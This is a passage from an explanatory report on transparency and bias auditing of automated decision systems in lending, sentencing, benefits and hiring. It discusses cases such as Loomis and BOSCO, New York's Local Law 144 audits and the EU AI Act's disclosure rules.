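The data can be wrong too. The invented lender could truthfully prove that its formula produced almost no gap in a city where both groups lived in the same areas. OATH addresses this problem by auditing real customers, whereas census figures describe residents, who may differ from loan applicants. Cryptography doesn't correct group labels either. If the labels were guesses based on postcodes, the lender could produce a valid proof of the wrong number.

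Finally, a proof of the gap doesn't show what causes it. The formula stays secret, so an auditor wouldn't learn about the 10 points for northern postcodes. She could ask for another proof, such as one that the postcode has zero weight, but she would have to suspect the postcode first. Even then, the lender could pass that test with a model that rewarded customers of a bank whose branches are all in the north.

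## What are the objections to disclosing more?

Even an organisation that doesn't discriminate may have good reasons to keep parts of its system secret. Disclosure could give away trade secrets, help applicants cheat, reveal private information about people in the data, or produce more information than anyone can use. How serious each problem is depends on who receives the material.

### A secret score in a criminal sentence

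A lender learns who repays by losing money on loans, and if it publishes its scoring formula, competitors can use that knowledge without having taken the losses. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but in *State v. Loomis* it also limited what a defendant could find out about his prison sentence.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years, partly because of his scores on COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica later audited for racial bias. The scores showed a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). Loomis suspected that COMPAS counted his sex against him. He could not find out how it weighed its inputs, because the developer considered this a trade secret (CDT, *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice*, 2017).

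Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. On 13 July 2016 all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. They reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records behind his score, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the decision. They let courts keep using COMPAS as long as judges received written warnings about it. One warning, eDiscovery Daily reports, was that the developer had used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors. Another was that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

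equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the company that sells COMPAS, emphasises that the score did not determine the outcome. But a warning that the method is secret can't tell a judge whether being male raised the score. The two sides disagreed even about this. Loomis argued that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, and the state argued that it only compared men with other men. Someone with access to the formula could have settled the question.

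Secrecy was less of an obstacle to measuring a disparity. ProPublica published a comparison of error rates that same year without needing the formula.

The court could also have let an expert for the defence read the formula in confidence, without making it public. In a later federal case, *United States v. Ellis*, a court ordered Cybergenetics to disclose the code of its DNA analysis software to the defence, despite the company's claim of trade secrecy.

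### The code behind Spain's electricity subsidy

Spain's Supreme Court gave secrecy much less weight in September 2025. The case concerned BOSCO, a government program that determines who qualifies for an electricity discount meant for vulnerable consumers. An electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, receives a green or red flag, and has to follow it. The program normally gives no reason for a red flag.

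According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, asked the responsible ministry in September 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to provide everything except the code. The ministry handed over a "functional analysis", which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases.

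Civio said it had found errors, including refusals of widows entitled to the discount. Only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). But Civio also blamed the complicated procedure and the lack of information about refusals for this shortfall, so it does not measure the program's errors.

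The government objected to releasing the code mainly on two grounds: copyright, which it held, and security. A senior government IT official warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach personal data, such as whether an applicant had a disability or was a victim of gender violence. The official said they might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more serious. Two lower courts accepted these objections.

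The Supreme Court agreed that the state held the copyright and that disclosure carried some risk, but ordered the government to give Civio the code. Copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the court found that this purpose applied much less to software a government had written to carry out its own duties.

The court reasoned that a security risk common to all source code can't by itself justify withholding it, or nobody could ever obtain any. Outside scrutiny can also expose flaws early, and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The court also gave weight to the lack of an independent authority to check programs like BOSCO.

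It also held that the functional description was not enough. A specification can state the correct rule for widows even if a programmer has coded it wrongly, so a reader needs the code to check whether the program follows the law.

Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard for algorithmic* (2025) presents the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The court was more cautious about source code, saying that transparency may "on occasion" require access to it. It ruled that Civio should receive the code but did not order the government to publish it. It suggested that a confidentiality agreement or a ban on sharing the code could protect the copyright, but imposed neither.

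Although Civio won the case, the government had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, which lists enforcing the ruling as a goal for 2026. The case files on Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional analysis and test cases but no source code. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Civio was preparing to use the ruling in requests to other public bodies.

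BOSCO is an unusually good case for disclosing code because the eligibility rules are public law, so Civio can compare each line with the regulation. No statute sets the correct weights for COMPAS or for the invented lender's score, so a reader would have no similar standard to check them against. Even with BOSCO's code, Civio would need records of past decisions to find out how many women had wrongly lost the discount.

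Trade secrecy is a fair argument against publishing a private company's formula, but a weak one when a public body wrote the software itself. It doesn't justify withholding the formula from a court or an auditor with a duty of confidentiality. The EU's Court of Justice already requires companies to submit disputed information to an authority or court, and a zero-knowledge proof could let a lender prove the size of its parity gap without revealing the formula. Approval rates by group are even easier to disclose, since a competitor could learn almost nothing from the lender's four counts about how it scores applicants.

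### Would applicants cheat?

Organisations often argue that people who know a decision system's rules will game them. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg concluded that people can do this only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure.

Their analysis starts from the fact that a lender can't observe in advance whether someone will repay. It has to rely on indicators, such as income. An applicant who knows the indicators may try to change them, and whether this harms the lender depends on three things:

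- how closely the indicator is tied to what the lender really wants to know
- how easily applicants can change it
- whether the changes lead to wrong decisions

The invented lender's three inputs give different results. Missed payments are closely tied to repayment, and an applicant can't easily erase one from her record. If she learns that each missed payment lowers her score by 10 points, her obvious response is to pay her bills on time, which is what the lender wants.

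Income is similar if she really earns more. She could also lie about it, but most applicants would guess even without seeing the formula that a higher income helps. With the formula, they would also know the exact cut-off. An applicant in the south with an income of €28,000 and no missed payments would know that she only had to claim another €2,000. The lender might not notice such a small exaggeration, but it can check by asking for payslips.

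Postcode is the easiest of the three to game. An applicant can use a cousin's address in the north for free instead of paying to move, and doing so makes them no more likely to repay. A false address would be enough to get the woman with €24,000 the loan.

The damage would be limited, because a northern postcode would change the decision for only about 171 of the 500 refused applicants. Whether approving them would be a mistake depends on whether living in the north predicts repayment. If it does, the lender has a good reason to keep the bonus secret from applicants, or at least to check where they live, but if it doesn't, the lender would lose nothing by dropping the postcode.

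False addresses would not help everyone equally, because a southern resident from group A is probably more likely than one from group B to have relatives in the north.

Large models may be easier to game than this one because they can use many inputs that are only loosely related to repayment. In the credit-file test by Blattner and colleagues, the targeted summary included whether a person had recently held a premium card. If a lender openly rewarded this, people might get the card just to improve their scores. Secrecy only partly prevents such gaming, since brokers and repeat applicants can learn a lot by trial and error.

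Gaming is a weaker objection when the criteria are already public. In the BOSCO case, the government argued, among other things, that the state had an interest in protecting its inspection and control functions, which resembles a worry about gaming. The Supreme Court dismissed this argument because the lower court had given no reasons for accepting it. France's family-benefit fund has more reason to worry about gaming because it uses its model to find households that may have been overpaid, but in January 2026 it published the code it currently uses.

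The objection about gaming applies to disclosure to people who might apply for a loan. An auditor who reads the formula isn't applying for one, and approval rates by group would not help anyone fake an application. The risk of gaming is a reason to keep some details from the public, mainly exact cut-offs and the weights of inputs that are easy to fake. Explaining a refusal to an applicant also carries some risk, since she could use the explanation to cheat next time. But if the lender leaves the postcode out of the explanation for this reason, she loses her only clue to the disparity.

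### Exposing people and copying models

The lender's formula contains no information about any particular borrower. The Spanish court noted that BOSCO's code likewise included no applicant's data. Records of individual decisions are much more sensitive, and even a count can expose someone. If a lender reports that it refused all three applicants from a small ethnic group, anyone who knows that a neighbour from that group applied learns that the neighbour was refused.

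Adding random noise to published counts reduces this risk, but it can also hide disparities that affect small groups. The strong privacy setting that Zaccour and colleagues tested adds noise of about 20 people per count, which would make the ratio for the 12 Asian women in New York's worked example meaningless. An auditor working in confidence could use the exact figures.

Explanations can leak information about the training data too. Models often behave slightly differently on the records they learned from, and a detailed explanation can expose the difference. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that some common types of explanation can reveal a significant amount about whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Revealing that a person's record was included can be harmful in itself, for example if the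 data cover only people who have been in debt counselling.

The leak is usually smaller if the model has learned general patterns and memorised little about individuals. Developers can encourage this by adding noise during training, though this normally makes the model somewhat less accurate. A letter with two reasons reveals far less than a full breakdown, and organisations can also round the figures in their explanations and limit how many each person receives.

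Detailed explanations can also help a competitor copy the model, and for a simple formula one letter may be enough. Suppose the invented lender had to provide everything on the Vienna expert's list except the formula. A northern applicant with an income of €28,000 and one missed payment would learn that she got 28 points for income, lost 10 for the missed payment and gained 10 for her postcode. If she knew the score was a simple sum, she could work out all three weights. One breakdown from a model with 518 variables and many decision trees would describe only a small part of its behaviour, so a competitor would need many more explanations to copy it.

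Privacy is a strong reason not to publish individual records or exact counts for very small groups. It can also limit what outside auditors see, as under the AI Act's exception for bias testing. But it is no reason to withhold a formula like the lender's, or approval rates for large groups.

### More information than people can use

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues tested what people gain from seeing inside a model. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others used an equivalent model without seeing inside it. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions. But those who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and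 correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

In the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, extra information likewise made people more likely to agree with a discriminatory model.

These experiments tested people judging one case at a time, as a refused applicant or a sentencing judge does. Eric Loomis might have learned little from reading the COMPAS formula by himself, but an expert working for him could have looked just for the effect of his sex and explained it briefly to the court.

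Specialists can do the same for the public. La Quadrature du Net did so with the code of the French fund's old models, which few benefit claimants could have read.

A company can also obscure the answer to a question about approval rates by handing over thousands of pages of technical documents. An auditor can guard against this by asking for specific material in a usable format.

Information overload is a good reason not to send applicants raw code or a long list of weights in place of an explanation, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation. But information overload doesn't justify withholding the same material from people who can analyse it, and it doesn't apply to every kind of public disclosure. For example, the invented lender's four approval counts fit in one sentence, and most readers could see from them that group B gets fewer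 loans.

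## What have rules requiring published bias results achieved?

Selection rates by group reveal little about how a model works, so a legislature could make companies publish them and let them keep the code secret. New York City has taken this approach to hiring since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. The law makes employers publish the impact ratios of the automated tools they use to screen applicants.

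### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) makes the employer or employment agency that uses an automated employment decision tool responsible for complying. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The vendor isn't responsible, but it can commission an audit for its customers to rely on, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law. The law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to a city office.

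Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. It also gives the source of the data and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it uses such a tool and which qualifications the tool assesses.

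The employer doesn't have to publish the full audit, the model's weights, the cut-off score or evidence that the tool predicts job performance. It also doesn't have to say which job the figures describe. The audit can leave out age and disability.

The department tells employers that this law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It enforces the law only against missing audits and notices. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

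Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score and 60% on an interview is outside the law, but if it reversed those weights, it would need an audit every year.

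### Searching for the audits

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find the published results (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything.

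| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these numbers reflect mass disobedience. An employer with no audit on its website may use no automated tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

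The students also had trouble recognising what they found. Only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audit reports were what the law requires. Many of the others were privacy notices, diversity statements or audits of something else.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below the warning level of 0.8. However, employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than a year of daily fines, which total at most $547,500. The researchers found that one employer had taken down a report containing ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

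Interviews with people in the new auditing industry, reported in a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), support this suspicion. Some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. These are recollections, and the interviewees may have seen an unusual selection of tools, but their accounts fit the small number of published audits and their good results.

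### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In this collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier count of nine in 386 because each audit contains many ratios. The city's worked example of a CV-screening tool has 23. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

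A single low ratio may also come from a very small group. In the city's example, the lowest ratio, 0.79, is based on 17 Native American women.

Missing group labels are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. The department doesn't let auditors infer the missing labels. This avoids errors from guessing people's ethnicity, but the published ratio then covers only applicants who gave this information.

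To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The city's example leaves out 250 people. If all of them were women the tool rejected, the ratio for women would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. For Native Americans, a group of 41 people, the selection rate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78 times the rate for white applicants.

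In the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the applicants of unknown background belonged to one group. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores would be nearly equal across groups even if the real tool were biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

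Even careful readers often could not tell what an audit described. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, or when the employer had started using the tool in 86%. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same calculations. The rules let employers share an audit, so the results on one company's page may come mostly from other companies' applicants.

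### How the city has enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants are unlikely to know when an employer should have published an audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's review.

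The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with questions about automated hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. They also rechecked 32 companies' published audits that the department had already reviewed, and found at least 17 possible problems, compared with the one problem the department had found. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

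The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask to see their tools working. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and so benefits if more employers need one.

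According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in 2026, and he made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The mayor also gave the department more money and staff that year, and it has a new research division for investigations that depend on data. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

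Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but employers could still comply by publishing figures that hide a disparity. The city's example combines applicants to several employers, and the department says those employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

### Four million job applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, show how much such pooling can hide. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. Applicants who scored at least 0.5 were recommended. The researchers count the rest as rejected, because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to look at those without a recommendation.

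The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and include about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the findings.

With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The ratio of the rate for Black applicants to the rate for white applicants is therefore 0.90, well above the warning level. Earlier research by pymetrics also found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny.

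The team then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They also corrected for the false alarms that are bound to occur in hundreds of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
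| Tested positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Some positions attracted far more applicants than others, so a tenth of the positions could account for a quarter of Black people's applications. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but about 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact.

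These disparities appeared even though the models used no information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one before use. A likely reason is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the people in pymetrics' test data.

About 60% of applicants in the study did not state their race, and fewer than half of the positions had enough data to test the results for Black applicants, so the team expects that it undercounted the problem. The team could not tell how well the scores predicted performance at work or whether a less discriminatory model was available, so it did not establish that any employer had broken the law. A news article, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), was less careful and reported that the system "discriminated" against Black and Asian applicants in these positions.

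The data also end before New York began enforcing its law, so the study did not examine audits published under it. The study is relevant to the law because of how auditors calculate ratios. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between pooled ratios and ratios for each position, and they recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

### How a pooled ratio hides a disparity

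Bana explained the effect to Dunham with a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and rejects it for finance jobs. Suppose an employer uses one tool for both kinds of job, and 200 people from each group apply for each:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.83 (group A) |
| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 (group B) |
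| Both jobs | 220 of 400 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 (group B) |

The employer could publish only the last row and appear to have no problem. A member of group B who wants to work in finance would not learn that the tool selects people like her two thirds as often as members of group A.

Pooling results across jobs can reverse a disparity when the groups apply for those jobs in different proportions. Suppose the tool selects 80% of group A's applicants and 72% of group B's for warehouse jobs, and 40% of group A's and 20% of group B's for finance jobs. Group B does worse in both. Now suppose each group has 400 applicants. If 300 of group B's apply to the warehouse and 100 to finance, and group A's numbers are the reverse, the overall selection rates are 59% for group B and 50% for group A.

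Pooling results across jobs can also make an employer look biased when neither job has a disparity. If the tool selected 80% of both groups for the warehouse and 40% of both for finance, the selection rates within each job would be equal. But if three quarters of group A applied to the warehouse and three quarters of group B applied to finance, with the rest of each group applying to the other job, the pooled rates would be 70% for group A and 50% for group B. The ratio would be 0.71 because of where people had applied.

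Ratios calculated separately for each job are unreliable when there are few applicants. An auditor can deal with this by publishing the pooled result along with the counts for each job, which readers couldn't work out from the total alone.

A table of group rates, however detailed, would not show whether the same people are turned away everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, a higher share than chance would produce. They could find this only because the records identified each applicant by the same code across employers.

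### Mortgage records that anyone can analyse

American mortgage lenders have to disclose much more than New York's employers. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most lenders report every application to the government, which publishes a version of the records without names. Each record includes the decision, the applicant's ethnicity, sex and income, the size of the loan and the neighbourhood of the property. Anyone can download the file and calculate a disparity, so the lender doesn't choose the measure or the comparison.

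In *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of the news organisation The Markup analysed more than two million mortgage applications from 2019. They compared people who were similar on 17 factors, including income and debt. Lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white applicants, and 40% more likely to refuse Latino applicants.

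Industry groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which lenders rely on heavily. If Black applicants had lower scores on average, that difference would explain some of the gap. Lenders report credit scores to the government, but the journalists could not have included them because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removes them from the public file to protect borrowers' privacy.

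The economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo tested the objection in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), using the confidential file, which included credit scores and automated underwriting recommendations. They found that differences in measured risk explained most of the disparity in refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and they attribute at least part of it to risks that the data did not record.

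The industry was therefore largely right that the missing variables mattered, but the remaining gap may not be trivial. If lenders refused 5% of white applicants, a gap of 2 percentage points would make refusal 40% more likely for a Black applicant with the same measured risk.

Adjusting for credit scores can show whether lenders treat people with the same score alike, but not whether the score itself is fair to both groups. The adjusted comparison would leave out any disadvantage built into the score, such as the omission of rent payments in Gillis's example.

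The public file gave journalists enough to find a disparity and ask lenders to explain it, but judging the lenders' explanations required the confidential file. New York's hiring audits usually don't give outsiders enough to find a disparity and ask for an explanation, because the summary contains no individual records and often doesn't name the job.

### What makes a published result useful

Readers need to know who had to publish. Mortgage lenders report under rules based largely on their size and the number of loans they make, so a missing report is noticeable. New York could get closer to this by requiring every large employer to file a statement each year, even if only to declare that it uses no covered tool. The department could then investigate false declarations.

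The results also have to be easy to find and compare. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a central public register in a machine-readable format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data. They also want old audits to stay available. They had seen employers and auditors replace an audit with a newer one at the same web address, which erased the only record of the tool's performance the year before.

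For hiring, the most useful figures would be the number of people who applied and the number selected in each group, listed separately for each job and employer, plus the number whose group is unknown. Anyone could then calculate an impact ratio, a parity gap or a margin of error. Very small groups would need protection, such as combining several years of data.

Employers also need a stronger reason to publish. At present, an employer that posts a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and it can avoid doing so by deciding that its tool is not covered. A legislature could raise the fines for not publishing. It could also give some legal protection to employers that publish a bad result and promptly fix the cause, but this might leave applicants the tool had already rejected without a remedy.

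## What can regulators require to be shown to them or to outside auditors?

A law can require confidential disclosure instead of making companies publish bias results. The organisation shows its internal material to an official or auditor who is legally bound to keep it secret. The hypothetical lender could hand over its formula, training data and past decisions without any competitor seeing them. The regulator could then publish a conclusion, order a change or impose a fine.

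Confidential disclosure resolves most of the objections to releasing more, but the audit then depends on the regulator. If its staff never ask for the material, or never use it to compare how the system treats different groups, nobody else can.

### What developers must write down under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed scheme of this kind. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The scheme applies to a list of high-risk uses, including lending, hiring and benefits. It places some duties on the developer of a system and others on the organisation that uses it, so a lender that builds its own model has both.

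A developer can declare that a listed system is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never covers systems that profile people, so it could not apply to a credit-scoring model.

The developer of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. It must also write technical documentation before the system goes into use, covering among other things:

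- what the system is designed to optimise, and how much its different parameters matter
- the main design choices, with the reasons for them and any assumptions about the people concerned
- where the training data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them
- how accurate the system is for particular groups
- tests for potentially discriminatory impacts, with logs and signed, dated reports

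Much of this is the outside-the-box material that a formula doesn't contain. The developer of the American health model would have had to record that the model predicted cost, and what the developer assumed the cost data represented. The lender would have to give its reasons for using postcodes if that was one of its main design choices.

However, the Act sets no maximum parity gap, and it doesn't expressly require the lender to build and test a version without the postcode. Small and medium-sized companies can also use a simplified form.

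### Who sees which records

An organisation that buys a high-risk system receives instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, known risks to fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. A bank could learn from them that a credit model works badly for one group, but the supplier is the first to judge whether such figures are appropriate.

The instructions also go into a public EU database, along with a short description of the system's inputs and operating logic, so any group figures in the instructions would become public. Entries for policing and migration systems go into a restricted section instead.

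Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score individuals, and life and health insurers must also assess a system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation sends the results to the national authority. Public bodies, but not private lenders, must also put a summary in the database. Most private employers that use a hiring tool don't have to do this assessment.

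The assessment doesn't have to include any measurements. The lender could name ethnic discrimination as a risk and describe its complaints procedure without calculating its approval rates.

Developers of systems used in lending, hiring or benefits assess their own compliance, and no outside auditor has to check it. Napolitano criticises this self-assessment as a gap in the law. Independent certifiers check only some biometric systems and certain products, such as medical devices.

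### When an authority can look inside

National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. For a bank, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Developers must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for its work. This access can be remote.

The rules for source code are stricter. The authority must make a reasoned request and satisfy two conditions:

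- Access is "necessary to assess the conformity of a high-risk AI system" with the Act's requirements.
- Tests and audits using the developer's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Treating code as a last resort makes some sense for bias, since data usually reveal a disparity better than code does, but less sense when the suspected problem is a programming error, as in the BOSCO case.

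"Source code" is also an awkward term for a model that learned its weights from data. The lender's 10 points for the north might be in a separate file that the code loads. The Act's paragraph giving independent certifiers a similar power refers to trained models and their "relevant parameters", but the paragraph on authorities mentions only source code. A company could therefore argue that it does not have to disclose the weights. The authority could reply that the EU's general market surveillance rules already let it demand technical information about a product, including embedded software.

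The authority must keep what it receives confidential, request only what is strictly necessary and delete the data when it no longer needs them.

Equality bodies, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, can also request the documentation. Since the 2026 amendment, they must request it through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. If the documents don't show whether there was a breach, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. In the childcare-benefit case, such a test could have helped the Institute find out what caused the disparity.

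The European Commission's AI Office takes over supervision of the developer when an AI system is built into a very large online platform. This could cover part of Facebook's advertising system, because tools that target job adverts are on the high-risk list. The AI Office can order a company to give it access and explanations. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help it, which is the Act's clearest route to an outside audit of job-advert targeting.

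Developers will also have to report some information without being asked. If a system leads to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, the developer must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Because this duty only covers breaches the developer knows about, one that has done little testing will have few to report.

### Duties that have not started

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They start on 2 December 2027 for lending, hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council say the duties were delayed because preparation of technical standards and national supervision ran late. EDRi calls the amendment a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply".

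The Act's rules on registration and on authorities' access were not postponed, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But like Article 86, they depend on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which were postponed. Developers also don't yet have to write the documentation that an authority would want to read.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could therefore introduce its formula in November 2027 and keep it unchanged for years without documenting it. It is debatable whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

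### Who decides what counts as fair?

The Act requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it. Technical standards will fill part of this gap. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities must presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard on bias, prEN 18283. The project began in August 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project's page at the German standards body DIN. The draft went out for public comment in October 2026, so it doesn't yet create a presumption of conformity.

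Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, a developer identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The developer records these groups in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation, along with the measures and tolerances it has chosen for its tests. The developer has to show that the results are acceptable, and a lack of evidence counts against it.

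The developer therefore makes the first decision about fairness, and the authority can challenge it. The lender might choose to test whether approved borrowers in both groups repay equally often, and could pass that test despite a parity gap of 20 points. Applicants would have no right to see the profile, so they could not object to the choice.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the standard's official scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". Read literally, this would give companies even more room by letting them decide which biases matter, though having to start from the Charter limits that freedom.

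The process of writing the standard is fairly closed. The European Ombudsman received a complaint that the public could not find out who sat on the responsible committee, which interests they represented or what its minutes contained. Critics of the current draft may also be too late to change the first version. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted a faster procedure that lets them skip the final vote if the consultation has a positive outcome, in which case they would deal with any comments in the next version.

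The European Commission can write its own specifications if the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. The presumption covers only compliance with the AI Act, so a court hearing a discrimination claim could still find the lender's postcode rule unjustified even if the lender had followed the standard.

### What data protection authorities can already demand

For now, European regulators have a stronger power under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a data protection authority order an organisation to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks. The authority can also carry out an audit, obtain personal data, and inspect premises and equipment. If it finds a breach, it can order changes, ban the use of the data or impose a fine. Article 58 does not require the authority to try other methods before asking for a formula.

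In the childcare-benefit case, this power helped the Dutch data protection authority identify a cause of the disparity that the Institute for Human Rights later measured. In 2020 the authority reported that the tax authority's risk model had used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator, and found this discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

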